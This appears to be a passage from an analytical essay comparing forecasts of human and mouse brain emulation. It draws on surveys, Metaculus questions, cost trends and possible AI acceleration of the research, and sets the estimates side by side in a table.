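Sandberg's S-curve with the Koh and Magee data gives slightly better than even odds of a human emulation by 2075, even counting the scenarios that never succeed. The median answer from neuroscientists was 10%.

The human dates are less precise than they look, because respondents had to choose from a list. After 2095, the only options were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". If people rounded to the nearest option as instructed, an answer of 2125 could mean anything from 2110 to 2137. A 90% date of 2200, the last option before "Never", mainly reflects doubt about whether emulation will happen at all.

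Low response rates are a concern, though the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't attract emulation enthusiasts in particular. The ambiguity of the word "emulation", which some respondents noted in their written comments, may be a bigger problem. The respondents were also experts on the brain, but a date for human emulation depends on computing, microscopy and funding as well. Their dates for emulating worms and mice are probably more informative, since those depend more on neuroscience and less on a huge increase in scale.

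Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, give a similar date for the worm. In August 2026, their estimate was 2050 for a digital model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour with at least 90% accuracy (*When will a digital model of the C. elegans nervous system*). Only 14 people contributed to the estimate.

### Metaculus on the human brain

More people have answered Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019). In October 2025 the combined estimate of 173 forecasters was November 2073, with a range from January 2042 to 2207. The range on such questions is normally the middle half of the forecast, so the forecasters put about a quarter of the probability before 2042 and another quarter after 2207. This middle half spans 165 years, compared with 27 years for Sandberg's conditional dates.

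The wider range seems more realistic because Sandberg's spread comes from one model with fixed distributions, while forecasters can also doubt the model or expect events it leaves out.

On a related Metaculus question, forecasters predicted the price of running the first human emulation for one hour of its subjective time. The median of 41 forecasts was $7,620, with a wide range from $138 to $381,000. At the median price, if the emulation ran in real time and the whole price paid for hardware that lasted five years, the hardware would cost about $330 million. A million dollars would then buy 0.003 of an emulation. In Sandberg's model, an overshoot of this size occurs only when hardware is the bottleneck.

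### Estimates from costs

Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, bases his forecast on what an emulation project would have to buy. In the Asimov Press essay, he estimates that researchers could produce an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years, probably with an investment of about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

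He calls these figures optimistic and says costs could easily be ten times higher. He also says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could push the human date to the end of the century.

Schons's central date, in the late 2040s, would require costs to fall much faster than they have so far. Mapping the wiring of a human brain for about $20 billion means spending 25 cents per neuron, but proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. Between the first worm connectome and recent work on small animals, the full cost per neuron fell by 2.2 orders of magnitude in about 40 years. At that pace, going from $1,000 to 25 cents would take more than 60 years. Comparing worms with mammals is crude, but Schons's date clearly depends on automated proofreading and cheaper microscopes cutting costs faster than in the past.

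The Asimov Press essay estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion, assuming automated proofreading but today's prices for microscopes and storage. That is more than its later estimate for the whole human emulation, so equipment would also have to become considerably cheaper.

Recording neural activity is harder to put on a trend line. According to the essay, electrodes in the 1980s could sample about five neurons 200 times a second, while optical methods now sample a million neurons 20 times a second, a 20,000-fold increase in data rate. Sampling every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take another 700-fold increase, which would come in the early 2050s at the same rate of growth.

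However, Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, thinks such recordings may not come until late this century, if at all. Optical methods reach only small parts of a large brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, so a higher data rate alone doesn't give access to every neuron. His forecast for mammals relies instead on inferring a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, an approach he considers speculative. If it fails, mammalian brains won't be emulated by the late 2040s, however cheap scanning becomes.

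### Comparing the dates

The forecasts differ in what they count as success and in how they treat the possibility that emulation never arrives.

| Forecast | What counts as success | Mouse | Human | Is "never" possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, S-curve with Koh and Magee data | Hardware, scan and neuroscience ready for one human emulation | No date | 2064 (middle half 2053–2080) | Yes, but the dates leave out the 20% of scenarios that fail |
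| Random-walk example | Computing power for level 6 on $230 million | No date | 2072, give or take 10 years | No |
| Igarashi | Whole-brain simulation at the cellular level | Around 2034 | Probably after 2044 | No |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Same causal structure and indistinguishable behaviour | 2065 | 2125 (10% by 2075, 90% by 2200) | Yes |
| Metaculus | Human brain "successfully emulated in full" | No date | 2073 (range 2042–2207) | No separate answer, but the question runs to 2300 |
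| Schons, in the Asimov Press essay | Convincing model of a generic brain | 2030s, or ten years later | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | No, and the dates assume success with a small brain |

Differing definitions probably explain much of the disagreement about mice. Igarashi's 2034 could be right for a simulation of a typical mouse, and the survey's 2065 for a copy of a particular one. Schons's definition falls in between. In his guide, he asks for a verified wiring diagram, detailed neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. But he expects the first models to combine data from many animals, so they wouldn't preserve any individual's memories or personality.

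For human brain emulation, definitions explain less of the gap between forecasts. The dates given by Schons and the surveyed neuroscientists are more than seventy years apart, and part of the reason must be funding. Schons describes what could happen if someone paid for an industrial programme, while the survey asked respondents what they thought would happen.

The 2073 estimate on Metaculus is close to Sandberg's median, which is in the early 2070s once his failures are counted. This agreement only weakly supports either date, because the estimates aren't independent. Forecasters on the site may well have read Sandberg's work, and Schons thanks Sandberg in his essay. The random-walk example also gives a date in the early 2070s, but only because it assumes level 6 and a budget of $230 million. With level 5, the same method gives 2049.

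### If AI does the research

All these methods could fail if AI starts doing most of the research. Farmer and Lafond's records contain several breaks in trend, and their hindcasting errors include the effects of those breaks. But people were doing the research when the breaks happened, so the errors are a poor guide to how far off forecasts would be if AI did most of it.

The 2026 forum memo on emulation and AI forecasts general AI within twenty years, probably within five to ten, and human emulation at least about a year later. Even with superintelligent help, researchers would have to learn how neurons change over time and test the method on mice before scanning a human brain. Growing neurons for experiments takes months, and preparing tissue takes weeks. Scanning a human brain in one year would require around 16,000 microscopes. According to the memo, six months is possible only if nearly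 everything works the first time.

Some evidence that AI could take over research comes from software. In the METR data discussed earlier, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has grown exponentially since 2019, but those tasks don't include laboratory work.

Emulation needs a great deal of work on living and preserved tissue as well as software. If AI can do a share f of a project s times faster, the project takes

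1 − f + f/s

of its original time. In an invented twenty-year programme in which 60% of the work is analysis and software, a tenfold speed-up of that part shortens the whole to about nine years. Unlimited speed shortens it only to eight. Schons makes a similar point in the Asimov Press essay, where he doubts that large gains at some steps will multiply across a long chain of physical ones.

The memo reaches a much shorter time because it assumes that the laboratory work can expand too. With about $10 billion of equipment, thousands of microscopes can work in parallel, so the minimum time depends only on the steps that must happen one after another. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone would pay for that capacity and whether the methods would work without years of trial and error. AI-based proofreading shows that one slow step can become much faster, but nobody has yet shown this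 for the whole chain.

AI may also explain why the forecast on Metaculus starts so early. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 forecasters give emulation a 1% chance of arriving before any other human-level digital intelligence. An emulated human must be lasting and sane to count, and Metaculus resolves the question as ambiguous if neither kind of intelligence exists by 2060. Yet the forecast for the first human emulation gives roughly a 25% chance of success before 2042. The two groups of forecasters aren't the same, but their answers are consistent if most early emulations come after human-level AI, and perhaps because of it.

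A forecaster can combine this possibility with a trend. Sandberg's S-curve gives about a 20% chance of emulation by 2053. Suppose AI that can run such a research programme also has a 50% chance of existing by 2050 and, if it does, a 50% chance of being used to produce an emulation within three years. If the two routes are independent, the total chance by 2053 is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%. If the chance of such AI is 80% instead of 50%, the total is 52%.
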